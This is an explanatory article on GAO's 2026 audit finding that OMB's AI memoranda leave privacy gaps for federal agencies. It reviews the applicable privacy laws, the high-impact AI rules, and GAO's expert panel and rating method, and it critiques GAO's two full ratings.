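# GAO's 2026 finding that White House AI guidance leaves privacy gaps

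## Who are GAO and OMB, and which privacy rules already bind federal agencies?

On 26 March 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on White House guidance to federal agencies about AI and privacy. GAO found that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which writes this guidance, had not specified the privacy risks that agencies should consider when they update their AI policies. GAO also compared the guidance with ten challenges to protecting privacy and concluded that OMB had fully addressed two and partially addressed the other eight.

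The Privacy Act of 1974, a general statute, already covers federal agencies' AI systems as it covers their older databases. GAO found that OMB has not explained well enough how to apply the general privacy rules to AI.

### GAO and OMB

The Budget and Accounting Act of 1921 created GAO to investigate the use of public money. It also created the Bureau of the Budget, which became OMB in 1970. GAO describes itself on its *About* page as an independent, non-partisan agency that works for Congress, while OMB is part of the Executive Office of the President.

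GAO can start a review on its own initiative, and either house of Congress or a committee with jurisdiction can also request one. It conducted the privacy review under the authority of its head, the Comptroller General, and addressed the report to six members of Congress. Three of them are ranking members (senior minority-party members) on committees that deal with commerce or government oversight.

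GAO's recommendations are formal suggestions, and it has no authority to compel agencies to act on them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *GAO and Inspector General Recommendations to Agencies* (2026). In *B-207783 April 1, 1983* (1983), a GAO lawyer explained that the law requires agencies only to report what they have done. The head of the agency must still send GAO and several congressional committees a written statement of "action taken or planned", now before the 181st day after the report, under the current text of the law on GovInfo, the government's publishing site. In 1983 the limit was the 61st day.

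An agency that disagrees with a recommendation can use the statement to explain why and then decline to act. Congress may respond by holding a hearing or passing a law, or it may do nothing. The Congressional Research Service reports that more than 5,000 GAO recommendations are open, and GAO gives priority status to about 450 of them.

OMB, by contrast, issues instructions. It also reviews agencies' budget requests before they reach Congress and clears their testimony and draft bills, as *Office of Management and Budget (OMB)* (Riccard, Brass and Schwemle, 2023) describes. These powers give agencies reasons to take its instructions seriously beyond the wording of any one document. OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, better known for reviewing regulations, handles privacy. It had the equivalent of 50 full-time staff for all of its work in fiscal year 2022. According to the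 Federal Privacy Council's *OMB Guidance*, the office's privacy duties include "developing Federal privacy policy" and overseeing how agencies carry it out.

OMB's instructions come in two main forms. A circular sets out standing policy that OMB expects to have a continuing effect for two years or more, according to its *Circulars* page. A memorandum usually deals with a narrower subject, and OMB often writes one to carry out a statute or a presidential order. For example, the President ordered OMB to revise two earlier memoranda, and within about ten weeks OMB replaced them with M-25-21 and M-25-22, the April 2025 memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. OMB can therefore act without waiting for Congress when new guidance is enough to fill a gap.

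### What counts as personal information

The rules protect personally identifiable information, or PII. OMB defines it as information that can "distinguish or trace an individual's identity", alone or combined with other information that is or could be linked to a specific person. Names, Social Security numbers, and dates and places of birth are obvious examples. Federal agencies also hold the medical and financial details they need to run health insurance and student loans, as well as tax returns and benefit records covering earnings, disability and family circumstances.

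The second half of the definition makes it much wider than a list of names and numbers. A table of hospital visits with the names removed may identify nobody on its own, but one row may identify a driver when read alongside a newspaper report of a car crash that gives the date, the town and the driver's age. Health.mil's *What is Personally Identifiable Information (PII)* (2021), a page from the military health system, warns that information that is not PII can become PII whenever someone makes additional information public. OMB also does not tie the definition to any particular technology. It asks agencies to assess, case by case, the risk that someone could identify a person, according to the archived federal page *Personally Identifiable Information (PII)*.

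Many government uses of AI raise no privacy questions. NASA, for example, has reported using AI to help planetary rovers pick out scientific specimens. But the Office of Personnel Management uses AI to recommend vacancies to people on the federal jobs website based on their skills. The rules below concern systems like this one, which use information about people.

### The Privacy Act, the impact assessment and Circular A-130

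The oldest of the main rules is the Privacy Act of 1974. It applies to any "system of records", which is a collection of information about individuals that an agency controls and retrieves by name or another identifier. The act limits what agencies may collect for such a system and how they may use it. It also forbids them to disclose a record without the person's consent unless an exception applies. One exception, "routine use", covers disclosures that the agency has announced in advance as compatible with its purpose in collecting the data.

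Whenever an agency sets up or changes a system of records, it must publish a notice. The notice identifies the types of data, the types of people they concern, the routine uses, and how people can see and correct their own records. These notices are the closest thing the public has to a catalog of government files on individuals.

Whether an agency has a "system of records" depends largely on how it retrieves information. An agency that stores a million letters from the public by date, and looks them up only by date, has no system of records, however personal the letters are. If its staff start using an AI search tool to find everything a named person has written, the same letters probably become a system of records.

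Congress took a different approach in the E-Government Act of 2002, where the duty depends on the technology and the method of filing does not matter. The act requires a privacy impact assessment (PIA), an analysis of how a federal system collects, stores, shares and manages personal information. Two events trigger it:

- The agency is about to develop or buy information technology that collects, maintains or disseminates information in identifiable form.
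- The agency is about to start a new collection of identifiable information by means of information technology, and will put the same questions to ten or more people. GAO counts AI as information technology here.

So an agency that bought a new computer system for those million letters would have to complete a PIA even if it never searched them by name. In both cases the agency must act beforehand, because the assessment is supposed to influence the design or the purchase.

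Circular A-130, *Managing Information as a Strategic Resource*, ranks below the statutes and is OMB's general policy on federal information. OMB last revised it in July 2016, replacing a version from 2000. The White House (2016) said the update was needed because information technology, security, data governance and privacy had changed so quickly since then. Most of the circular covers ordinary management, such as planning, budgets, staff and equipment. Its second appendix covers PII and requires each agency to develop, document, maintain and oversee an agency-wide privacy program. Riccard and colleagues note that agencies must also watch for privacy risks from the time information is collected until it is destroyed.

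The senior agency official for privacy runs the program. OMB redefined the post in September 2016 in memorandum M-16-24. It wanted the official to have a central leadership role, expertise in privacy, and a rank high enough to deal regularly with the agency's leaders. Regular contact matters because a privacy officer can do little about a new system if they first hear of it on the day it goes live.

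The presidential order behind that memorandum, Executive Order 13719 of February 2016, also established the Federal Privacy Council, the main forum where agencies work together on their privacy practices. GAO suggested that OMB could share what is known about AI and privacy through this council or through the Chief AI Officer Council, a similar body for the officials in charge of AI, instead of issuing a new memorandum for everything.

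Some agencies must also follow laws on particular kinds of data, such as health information and student records. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards laboratory, publishes a catalog of security and privacy controls and a voluntary framework for managing privacy risk.

### Applying general rules to AI

GAO states that all of these requirements "also apply when agencies are using AI that involves PII", though most were written too early to mention AI. The Privacy Act dates from 1974, and OMB finished Circular A-130 more than six years before the release of ChatGPT.

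Suppose an agency wants to buy a language model that reads disability claims and drafts a summary of each for a caseworker. Staff look up claim files by Social Security number, so the files form a system of records, and the agency must check that its published notice still describes what it does with them. The model is new technology that handles identifiable information, so the agency must complete a PIA before buying it. The senior official for privacy should be involved from the start. Up to this point, the general rules are reasonably clear.

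The privacy staff writing the assessment then have to work out whether the model could reveal one claimant's diagnosis in a summary of someone else's claim, how to test for that without exposing real diagnoses, and what the assessment should tell the public about it. The general rules require the agency to protect the information but offer little help with these questions. GAO examined five OMB documents, including Circular A-130, and found no specific direction in them on keeping sensitive data safe while evaluating a model or on how to cover AI in a PIA.

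A rule's age is not a defect in itself, because a rule that names no technology does not go out of date when the technology changes. The twelve experts whom GAO consulted recommended "technology-neutral rules" for this reason. A definition of PII that listed the risky file formats of 2016 would be useless by now. The disagreement is about whether OMB has turned the general rules into direction that an agency's privacy staff can use on an AI system, or has left each agency to work it out alone.

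There is some evidence that agencies wanted help. In September 2022, GAO reported on the privacy programs of 24 major agencies. Privacy officials at 20 of them described applying privacy requirements to new technologies, including AI, as a challenge, and 13 of the 20 attributed this to a lack of federal guidance or a lack of knowledge and expertise. The figure of 13 is limited evidence of a need for guidance because it combines both causes, and a new memorandum would address only the first. It also predates both of the 2025 memoranda.

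OMB has also applied general privacy rules to new situations before. The Federal Privacy Council lists 40 pieces of OMB guidance that bear on privacy, from 1975 to 2025, and quite a few of them do this. In 1987, OMB issued guidance on how the Privacy Act applied to "call detail" programs, which track telephone calls. It covered privacy policies on federal websites in 1999. In 2010 it covered agencies' use of outside websites and applications, and followed that guidance with a model PIA in 2011. Only two of the 40 titles, those of M-25-21 and M-25-22, mention artificial intelligence.

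The nearest comparison for what more specific direction might look like is the National Archives' guidance on the Federal Records Act, which is as general as the Privacy Act and also predates AI. The National Archives issued the guidance in August 2026 to explain which AI materials agencies have to preserve, as Graham (2026) reported in *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records*. *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* covers five common uses, including drafting a document and summarizing a meeting, and explains what makes the resulting material a federal record. Factors include whether the agency relied on the material in making a decision and whether staff circulated it to others. A records officer can apply the memorandum to a particular chatbot transcript. However, the National Archives limited it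 to records management and stated that it sets no policy on privacy.

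## What does OMB's AI guidance tell agencies to do about privacy?

OMB's two AI memoranda of April 2025 require agencies to update their privacy policies, include privacy staff on the boards that govern AI, and protect personal information in contracts with AI vendors. When AI drives important decisions about people, agencies must also write down how it could affect privacy. OMB leaves most other privacy questions to the Privacy Act, the E-Government Act and Circular A-130.

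### From Executive Order 14110 to the 2025 memoranda

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI, which directed OMB to tell agencies how to govern their own AI. OMB, then led by Shalanda Young, responded with two memoranda. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), issued as M-24-10 on 28 March 2024, set the rules for using AI. *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), issued as M-24-18 six months later, set out what agencies should require of vendors when buying AI.

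President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which led to the two replacement memoranda of 3 April.

Two statutes also require OMB to issue guidance on AI, so it could not simply have withdrawn the 2024 guidance. One of them, the Advancing American AI Act, directs OMB to address issues it considers relevant "to ensure appropriate use and protection of privacy and Government data". The clause appears in OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), a response to public comments on the draft of M-24-10. OMB therefore already has the authority to write privacy rules specific to AI.

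### Strategies, policies and boards

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which OMB issued as M-25-21, is mainly about speeding up the use of AI. It directs agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" while keeping strong safeguards for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. It does not cover general issues about federal information or replace broader policies, so agencies have to read it alongside Circular A-130. It also excludes AI in national security systems.

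The large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act had 180 days to publish an AI strategy. Each strategy must include plans for managing AI risks, "including risks related to information security and privacy".

A second deadline, which matters more for privacy, gave all agencies 270 days, until 29 December 2025, to revisit their internal policies on IT infrastructure, data, cybersecurity and privacy, and update them where necessary. OMB gives examples of what to look at for the first three, such as system authorizations and continuous monitoring under cybersecurity, but none for privacy. GAO's finding about unspecified privacy risks concerns this update. The wording supports the finding, because a privacy official could read the clause closely and still not know which parts of the agency's policy AI has made out of date.

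Agencies had the same 270 days to develop a policy on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The policy should set out acceptable uses and establish "adequate safeguards". OMB does not mention personal information here, although the risk of staff pasting case files into a chatbot is an obvious reason to have such a policy.

Each large agency must have an AI governance board to coordinate the work. A deputy secretary or equivalent must chair the board, and privacy must be among the fields represented. Across government, the Chief AI Officer Council, chaired by OMB, is supposed to coordinate the work and develop shared templates and technical resources. The council could circulate a model privacy assessment for AI, but OMB did not ask for one or reserve any seats for privacy officials. The council expires in April 2030 unless OMB extends it.

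### High-impact AI

The most demanding rules apply only to high-impact AI. Vought defines this as AI whose output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

- a person's or organization's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
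- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information.

A system stays in the high-impact category even if a human checks its output. OMB also lists 15 groups of uses that it presumes to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis and identifying criminal suspects. An agency can rebut the presumption for a particular use, but an official must notify the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the determination and the reasons for it.

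Whether an AI system is high-impact depends on what the agency does with the output, not on how much personal data the system contains. A chatbot that drafts routine letters from millions of tax files is probably not high-impact. The model from the previous section that summarizes disability claims might not be either, if caseworkers still read the files and decide from them. If they decide from the summary, the model is high-impact.

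"A principal basis" therefore leaves agencies much room for judgment. For example, OMB's list includes pre-employment screening for federal jobs, yet the government's personnel agency advised in August 2026 that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants likely does not need the extra risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The two positions are compatible if the AI only assists and a person's judgment is the real basis for the decision, but that is hard to establish from outside. OMB also words the test inconsistently. A footnote to M-25-22 paraphrases it as "the primary basis", which is narrower because a decision can have several principal bases but only one primary one. The footnote refers back to M-25-21 for the meaning, so the broader wording should prevail.

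### The seven minimum practices

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they follow seven practices for each high-impact use. GAO published its report eight days before that deadline. Vought requires agencies to:

1. Test the AI before deployment and prepare plans to reduce its risks. An agency without access to the model or its data can query the service and study the outputs.
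2. Complete an AI impact assessment.
3. Monitor the AI in use, including for effects that may violate privacy law.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Ensure suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

The AI impact assessment addresses privacy more than any other practice in the guidance. The agency must complete it before deploying the AI and update it periodically. The assessment first describes the AI's purpose and its expected benefit compared with the agency's current process. It then summarizes the data used to design, train, test and operate the AI, including how the agency or vendor collected and prepared the data and whether it suits the purpose.

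The agency must then document the potential impacts on the public's privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and describe any measures it plans in response. The assessment "should reference privacy impact assessments" where relevant. The two documents remain separate, and OMB does not explain how to divide the work between them. A footnote on privacy impact assessments cites the E-Government Act and OMB's 2003 guidance.

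The rest of the assessment covers costs, a schedule for reassessment, and a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI. Finally, a named person signs to accept the risk. OMB does not require the reviewer or the person who signs to have privacy expertise.

A waiver is one of two ways an agency can avoid following the practices. Its Chief AI Officer can waive one or more of them for a specific system after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this power, must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and must certify each year that it is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary.

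Pilots are also exempt if they are of "limited scale and duration" and the Chief AI Officer has certified them. The agency should let people opt in and out when possible, and must still apply the practices where practicable. OMB sets no maximum number of people or months, and it requires agencies to publish their waivers but not their pilot certifications. This makes the pilot exemption easier to apply too broadly than the waiver.

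If a high-impact use does not comply and neither exception applies, the agency must safely stop using the AI. M-24-10 included a similar requirement, and one commenter on the draft doubted that OMB had the authority to impose it. OMB cited the two AI statutes and its long-standing power over federal information policy, but declined to commit in advance to penalties such as withholding budget approval.

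### Privacy when agencies buy AI

M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), has clearer privacy duties, partly because a contract gives the agency something to enforce. It requires policies and contract terms that ensure compliance with privacy law whenever an agency buys AI that will handle PII. The senior agency official for privacy must have "early and ongoing involvement", starting while the agency is still defining what it needs and before it asks vendors for bids. At that stage the official can still argue for a system that uses less personal data.

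Agencies must also have processes to control what vendors do with government data. These should address two limits in particular:

- A vendor may collect and retain agency information only when "reasonably necessary" for the purposes of the contract.
- Contracts should permanently prohibit vendors from using non-public agency data, or the outputs the AI produces from it, to further train publicly or commercially available AI, unless the agency explicitly consents.

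The ban on training matters because a vendor that trains a commercial model on benefit files may not be able to remove that data from the model when the contract ends. But the agency can consent to the training, and OMB does not require it to ask the people the files describe or even its own privacy official first.

The rules apply to contracts put out to bid on or after 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when agencies renew or extend them. They exclude common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that corrects grammar. OMB is less clear about contractors who use AI on their own initiative. Its scope clause excludes AI that a contractor uses "incidentally", but its privacy paragraph covers contractors' use of AI on federal PII. A contractor's employee who runs claim files through a chatbot to save time could fall under either provision. Vought tells agencies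 to consider requiring vendors to disclose such uses.

The General Services Administration, a central buyer for the government, has since written standard contract language for AI. It was due to take effect on 19 October 2026, with some changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

### What OMB kept, dropped and reworded

In 2024, OMB used two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, which it has since replaced with one, "high-impact" AI. The table compares the main provisions on privacy, notice and opt-out. The provisions on impact assessments, notice, appeal and opt-out apply only to AI in these categories.

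| Subject | 2024 memoranda | 2025 memoranda | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General privacy policies | Remain in force; OMB mentions privacy by name | Remain in force; OMB refers only to "more general Federal policies" | Reworded |
| Agencies' internal privacy policies | No deadline for updating them | Update where necessary within 270 days | Added |
| AI impact assessment | Document the potential risks | Document potential impacts on privacy and refer to the PIA if relevant | Privacy added |
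| Public notice | Plain-language inventory entry, plus timely notice to people who use the service and are likely to be affected | Public inventory only | Mostly dropped |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Notify the person and say how to contact the agency | None | Dropped |
| Human review and appeal | Where practicable | When appropriate | Kept |
| Opt-out | A human alternative where practicable, with exceptions | Only in pilots, when possible | Mostly dropped |
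| Privacy official's role in purchases | Early and ongoing, for AI in general | Early and ongoing, for AI involving PII | Narrowed |
| Choosing vendors | Consider how they protect PII, including with privacy-enhancing technologies | None | Dropped |
| Vendors training AI on agency data | Contracts should prohibit it for public or commercial AI | The same, for non-public data, unless the agency consents | Reworded |

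Some of these changes strengthen privacy. M-24-10 set no deadline for updating privacy policies and did not mention PIAs, so GAO's main criticism is about a duty that OMB created only in 2025. OMB also kept, with some changes, a short passage on models that reveal their training data.

M-24-18 was much more detailed than its replacement, M-25-22. AGORA's *OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition in Government* (2024), a plain-text copy of M-24-18 in a database of AI policies, includes several more provisions that OMB dropped. Vendors of AI that affected rights or safety had to report serious malfunctions within 72 hours, or within a time suited to their severity. OMB encouraged agencies buying general-purpose generative AI to ask for test results on "data privacy risks". Contracts for systems that recognize faces or fingerprints were to limit how long PII stayed in logs and restrict its reuse.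 In M-25-22, OMB instead promised separate "playbooks" on biometrics and generative AI.

The biggest loss is notice to individuals. M-24-10 required an agency to tell people when its use of AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits. M-25-21 drops this requirement but keeps the appeal, so people may have a right to human review of an AI-enabled decision and never learn that AI was involved. OMB does not explain the omission in M-25-21, though it states that risk policies should contain "the minimum number of requirements necessary".

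OMB's 2024 response to comments, which covers 208 submissions, does not directly explain why OMB left privacy as a whole to other policies, but it gives reasons for decisions on related subjects. OMB rejected more detailed notice rules because government decisions vary too much for a single standard and because other laws on notice still applied. It left out recordkeeping on procurement and system security because "an array of existing laws and policies" already covered them. When commenters asked OMB to amend its Privacy Act guidance so that agencies could test AI for bias more easily, it replied that this was beyond the memorandum's scope.

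The shared reasoning seems to be that an AI memorandum should cover only what is specific to AI. Young put it much the same way in M-24-10, which excluded issues that arise whether an agency uses AI or any other software. This makes sense for rules on who may open a personnel file, for example, but it is a weaker reason for leaving out privacy problems that exist only because of AI. OMB's definition of AI risk excluded those problems too, in both 2024 and 2025.

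### An example: flagging benefit claims for fraud

Suppose an agency that pays disability benefits wants to buy a model that gives each claim a fraud score. The agency will hold payment on any claim above a certain score until an investigator reviews it.

OMB's list includes detecting fraudulent use of government services, so the agency must presume that the model is high-impact. The agency would struggle to rebut this because the score alone stops the payment. It would have a stronger case if investigators read every claim and the score only decided the order.

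The agency must involve the privacy official before it invites bids. As with the model that summarizes claims, the agency needs a PIA and an up-to-date Privacy Act notice. Where practicable, it must disclose in the invitation to bid that the use is high-impact. The contract must cover privacy and the use of government data, and it should bar the vendor from training its commercial products on the claims without the agency's consent.

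Before launch, the agency tests the model and completes the AI impact assessment. The privacy part might cover what the model infers about claimants' health or households, who can see the scores, and what happens to someone it wrongly flags, but OMB does not list these topics. An independent reviewer comments and an official signs. Once the model is running, the agency monitors it, trains the investigators, and lists the use in its public inventory.

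A claimant whose payment stops should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, which the agency can provide through its existing appeals process. M-25-21 does not require the agency to mention the score. M-24-10 did require notice in such cases, and gave "deeming a transaction fraudulent" as an example, but it let agencies delay the notice during an active investigation. Other law may still entitle the claimant to an explanation of why the money stopped. Neither memorandum gives the claimant a right to opt out. M-24-10 had an opt-out requirement, but it exempted AI that agencies use solely against fraud.

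The agency could also start with a pilot in one region. If the Chief AI Officer certified the pilot, the seven practices would apply only where practicable, and the agency would probably conclude that it could not let people opt out of a fraud check. It would still have to complete the PIA first, because the E-Government Act requires it and OMB's pilot exemption does not cover that requirement.

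## How did GAO test the guidance, and what did it find?

GAO's March 2026 report, *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance*, rates how well OMB's guidance addresses a list of problems that GAO drew from a panel of experts. A partial rating means that agencies lack help with a problem. GAO did not assess whether OMB had obeyed a law or a presidential order. The text of the guidance supports the main finding that gaps remain. The two full ratings are harder to defend, because GAO seems to have applied a more lenient standard to them than to the other eight.

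### An audit that changed its purpose

GAO began the audit in July 2024, when Executive Order 14110 was still in force. It originally planned to check whether OMB, the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology had carried out the privacy tasks the order set for them. One of OMB's tasks was to ask the public for information that might help it revise its guidance on privacy impact assessments.

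In September 2024, GAO published an audit of this kind on another part of the order. It covered 13 requirements on managing AI and finding staff for it, each with a clear deliverable due by the end of March 2024. Compliance is fairly easy to judge in such audits because the President has already said what each agency must produce and by when.

After President Trump rescinded the order and OMB replaced its AI memoranda, GAO assessed the new guidance and kept the three agencies' earlier work only as background. GAO had already held its expert panel by then, and it measured the guidance against the panel's list of problems instead of the order. The panel had described what makes privacy hard to protect but had not said what OMB should write about it, so GAO had to decide how much guidance on each problem would be enough.

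### The panel of 12 experts

The panel met by video on 13–15 January 2025. GAO drew candidates from its previous AI panels, staff suggestions, and a list it had made for an earlier report on generative AI. It sorted them by employer and by whether their expertise was in building tools that protect personal data, running AI that uses such data, or shaping policy and law.

The final 12 included three people each from federal agencies, academia, nongovernmental organizations and private industry. GAO writes that it picked three people from each kind of institution for each of the three areas of expertise, but that would make 36. A total of 12 would fit one person for each combination of institution and expertise.

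The members included Cynthia Dwork, a Harvard computer scientist, and Deirdre Mulligan, a senior White House technology official in the last days of the Biden administration. GAO asked all 12 about investments, income and relationships that might affect what they said, and none reported a conflict that would keep them from taking part. The three federal members worked on technology policy, data management and health privacy. GAO lists none of them as a senior agency official for privacy, the person who has to apply OMB's guidance.

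GAO sent the panelists definitions in advance of "risk," a possible harm to privacy such as a data breach, and "challenge," an obstacle to preventing such harm. GAO recorded and transcribed the sessions, including the written chat. One analyst corrected each transcript against the audio, and a second checked the corrections. GAO then used the transcripts to list 10 risks and 13 challenges.

The record of what the experts said is therefore probably accurate, but how GAO turned three days of discussion into 23 items is less clear. GAO does not report how many of the 12 experts raised or agreed with each item. It also says neither list is exhaustive, so a different panel might have produced 8 challenges or 20. "Two out of ten" describes how OMB did on this list, not the overall quality of its privacy guidance.

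### Ten challenges and five documents

GAO checked only whether OMB's AI guidance identified these kinds of risks, without giving a separate rating for each. It rated the guidance on ten of the challenges.

The other three were gaps in the law, the slow pace of legislation, and "privacy skepticism", the belief that privacy is unattainable. GAO set them aside because it thought it unreasonable to expect OMB guidance to address them. OMB can propose laws to Congress but cannot enact them, which explains the first two exclusions better than the third. GAO kept the public's poor understanding of AI on the list, and if OMB guidance can improve that, it could presumably also influence skeptical officials who build AI systems.

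GAO then compared the ten challenges with five OMB documents:

- Circular A-130, the general policy on federal information, from 2016
- M-19-23, from 2019, on planning and staffing for evidence-based policymaking
- M-25-05, from January 2025, on open government data
- M-25-21, on using AI
- M-25-22, on buying AI.

GAO reviewed the two AI memoranda and three other documents that they cite. It left out cited guidance that does not apply to agencies' own AI, such as a 2020 memorandum on regulating AI outside government. It also left out OMB's 2003 guidance on privacy impact assessments, which M-25-21 cites, without explaining why. This omission matters for the transparency rating because GAO's objection there was about those assessments. However, including the guidance would probably not have changed the result, since a document from 2003 is unlikely to contain advice on modern AI.

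GAO's explanations of the ratings rely almost entirely on the two AI memoranda. They mention Circular A-130 once, in a footnote, and never mention the documents on open data and evidence-based policymaking.

OMB issued one more relevant memorandum before GAO's January 2026 cut-off. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), dated 11 December, requires agencies that buy large language models to request certain documents from the vendor. These include model, system or data cards, which often summarize how the developer trained the model and what risks it identified. GAO's panel had suggested that agencies publish model cards to build public trust. But OMB wanted the documents in order to check that models are truthful and politically neutral, and the memorandum does not mention privacy or require agencies to publish the cards. The memorandum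 would have added a little to the evidence on transparency without filling the gap.

### The ratings and who gave them

GAO rated each challenge "fully addressed" if the guidance covered all of its components, "partially addressed" if it covered some, and "not addressed" if it covered none. Two analysts reviewed the guidance to reach agreement on each rating. GAO does not report how often they disagreed at first.

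| Challenge | Rating | What GAO found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Federal staff's skills in AI and privacy | Full | Nothing |
| Scaling AI with privacy protections | Full | Nothing |
| Evaluating models that involve sensitive data | Partial | How to avoid exposing the data |
| Separating sensitive data from products | Partial | How to store data so that the sensitive part can be separated |
| Best practices for reducing privacy risks | Partial | Clear rules for AI that agencies build themselves |
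| Performance metrics and incentives | Partial | Measures of AI's effects on privacy |
| Public understanding of AI | Partial | Ways to ensure that people understand what they consent to |
| Access to privacy-protecting technology | Partial | Tools for protecting sensitive data |
| Transparency about the use of sensitive data | Partial | How to cover AI in privacy impact assessments |
| Trade-offs between performance and privacy | Partial | Any specific discussion of the trade-offs |

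GAO sent OMB the preliminary ratings so that OMB could point out any guidance the analysts had missed. By January 2026, OMB had identified none, and it did not comment on the draft report. Its silence is weak evidence that it agreed, because OMB officials had also declined to meet the auditors for GAO's *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025). That report described existing AI requirements and contained no ratings for OMB to dispute.

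GAO's analysts rated the guidance, as Biometric Update's *Key privacy gaps in Washington’s AI policy not addressed, audit find* correctly reported. FedScoop's *OMB’s AI guidance falls short on privacy, watchdog says* wrongly credited the ratings to the panelists, reporting that they identified 10 challenges and "found that OMB guidance only fully addressed two". The panel identified 13 challenges, and it could not have judged M-25-21 or M-25-22 because OMB issued them 11 weeks after it met. LawAI, which employs one of the panelists, similarly credits the panel with the list of challenges and GAO with the recommendations in *Mackenzie Arnold Participates in GAO Panel on AI Privacy Risks* (2026).

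The mistake makes the ratings look more authoritative than they are. The experts' standing makes the list of problems more credible, but the ratings depend on how GAO's staff read a few public documents, which anyone can read and rate for themselves.

### The first full rating: workforce skills

According to the panel, agencies struggle to hire people who know enough about both AI and privacy, and to train the staff they have. GAO found that OMB had fully addressed this challenge, citing several passages in M-25-21. Under the memo, federal staff are responsible for learning at least the basics of using AI responsibly, and agencies should use existing AI training and add their own where needed. OMB also strongly encourages agencies to prioritize recruiting, developing and retaining technical talent.

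Neither these passages nor the rest of the workforce section mentions privacy. The best support is in a definition that GAO did not cite. Vought aims the training at staff in "AI and AI-enabling roles", which he defines to include privacy and contracting officials. An agency that follows this advice should therefore teach its privacy staff about AI, but the section does not include advice to teach engineers about privacy.

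GAO also relied on U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (2022), or the AI Training Act. It requires OMB to provide AI training at least once a year, in coordination with the General Services Administration (GSA). The training must cover the risks of AI, "including discrimination and risks to privacy", and ways to reduce them. OMB must update the program at least every two years and have a way to measure participation.

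The act covers more than the contracting staff its full title suggests. It also includes employees who manage programs or who design and test systems, and agency heads can add anyone else. It excludes the Defense Department and the National Nuclear Security Administration, and it expires in October 2032. A bill introduced in June 2025 would broaden the coverage and make GSA responsible for the program, according to congress.wiki's *AI Training Extension Act of 2025* (2025).

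GSA's *Empowering responsible AI* (2024), a December blog post, reported more than 14,000 registrations from nearly 200 government organizations for the training's 21 sessions that fall. Participants could choose among tracks on acquisition, leadership and policy, and technical subjects. They gave the series an average satisfaction rating of 92%, but GSA did not report how many people finished it or what they learned about privacy.

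The full rating is defensible if the AI Training Act counts, because the act is the only source GAO cited here that requires anyone to teach federal staff about privacy risks. However, GAO set out to grade OMB's guidance, and M-25-21 mentions the act only in a footnote. The act also doesn't address hiring problems, which GAO blames on uncompetitive pay and a slow recruitment process. GAO qualified the rating with "if effectively implemented" and acknowledged in a footnote that agencies had recently reported trouble finding and training people to work with generative AI.

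### The second full rating: scaling

Privacy protections that work for one set of data may fail when an agency extends its AI to another. Suppose the model that summarizes disability claims has a filter, tuned to the agency's standard claim form, that keeps diagnoses out of the summaries. If the agency then gives the model doctors' letters, the filter may miss a diagnosis in the middle of a paragraph. The panel described this challenge as protecting privacy at a scale that works across "multiple different datasets and scenarios".

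GAO again cited passages from M-25-21. In one, Vought tells agencies to scale up AI by putting appropriate resources into nine areas, the seventh of which is privacy. In another, he tells them to reuse "existing tools, processes, and resources for AI governance" to avoid creating more bureaucracy. GAO's paraphrase drops the word "governance", which makes the advice seem to be about AI tools in general. GAO also cited the advice to recruit people with experience scaling AI, which does not mention privacy.

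None of these passages would lead the agency to test its filter on the doctors' letters. The rules for high-impact AI come closer, though GAO did not cite them here. They require monitoring that can detect changes to "the context of use or associated data". They also require testing and human review, where feasible, for effects that may violate privacy law. Agencies must also plan to reassess a system after a significant modification, which can include a change in scope. But these rules would not cover the claims model if caseworkers still read the files and based their decisions on them. Based on the evidence GAO presented, OMB had only partially addressed scaling.

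### Would the same standard have passed any of the other eight?

At least one of the eight, privacy-protecting technology, would have passed if GAO had judged it as it judged scaling. GAO credited OMB's advice to give AI developers adequate computing infrastructure and software, saying this could help agencies put privacy protections in place. It reasoned in much the same way about scaling, where it did not ask for any particular method. On technology, however, it marked OMB down for not specifying tools to protect sensitive data, such as those for differential privacy.

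The challenge of evaluating models would probably have passed too. OMB requires agencies to test high-impact AI before deployment and to document its potential impacts on privacy. It also warns that models may reveal details of their training data. These provisions are more specific to privacy than anything GAO cited on scaling.

If GAO had instead required specific direction on privacy throughout, the rating for scaling would have dropped to partial. The rating for workforce skills would have dropped too, unless GAO counted the AI Training Act.

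GAO could reasonably reply that these challenges differ, though it does not make that distinction. A general instruction to invest in skills and scaling may be useful because they are partly matters of money and management, but someone who has to keep real diagnoses out of a test report needs a method. GAO also does not list the "components" that guidance must cover to earn a full rating, so readers cannot check whether OMB covered them all.

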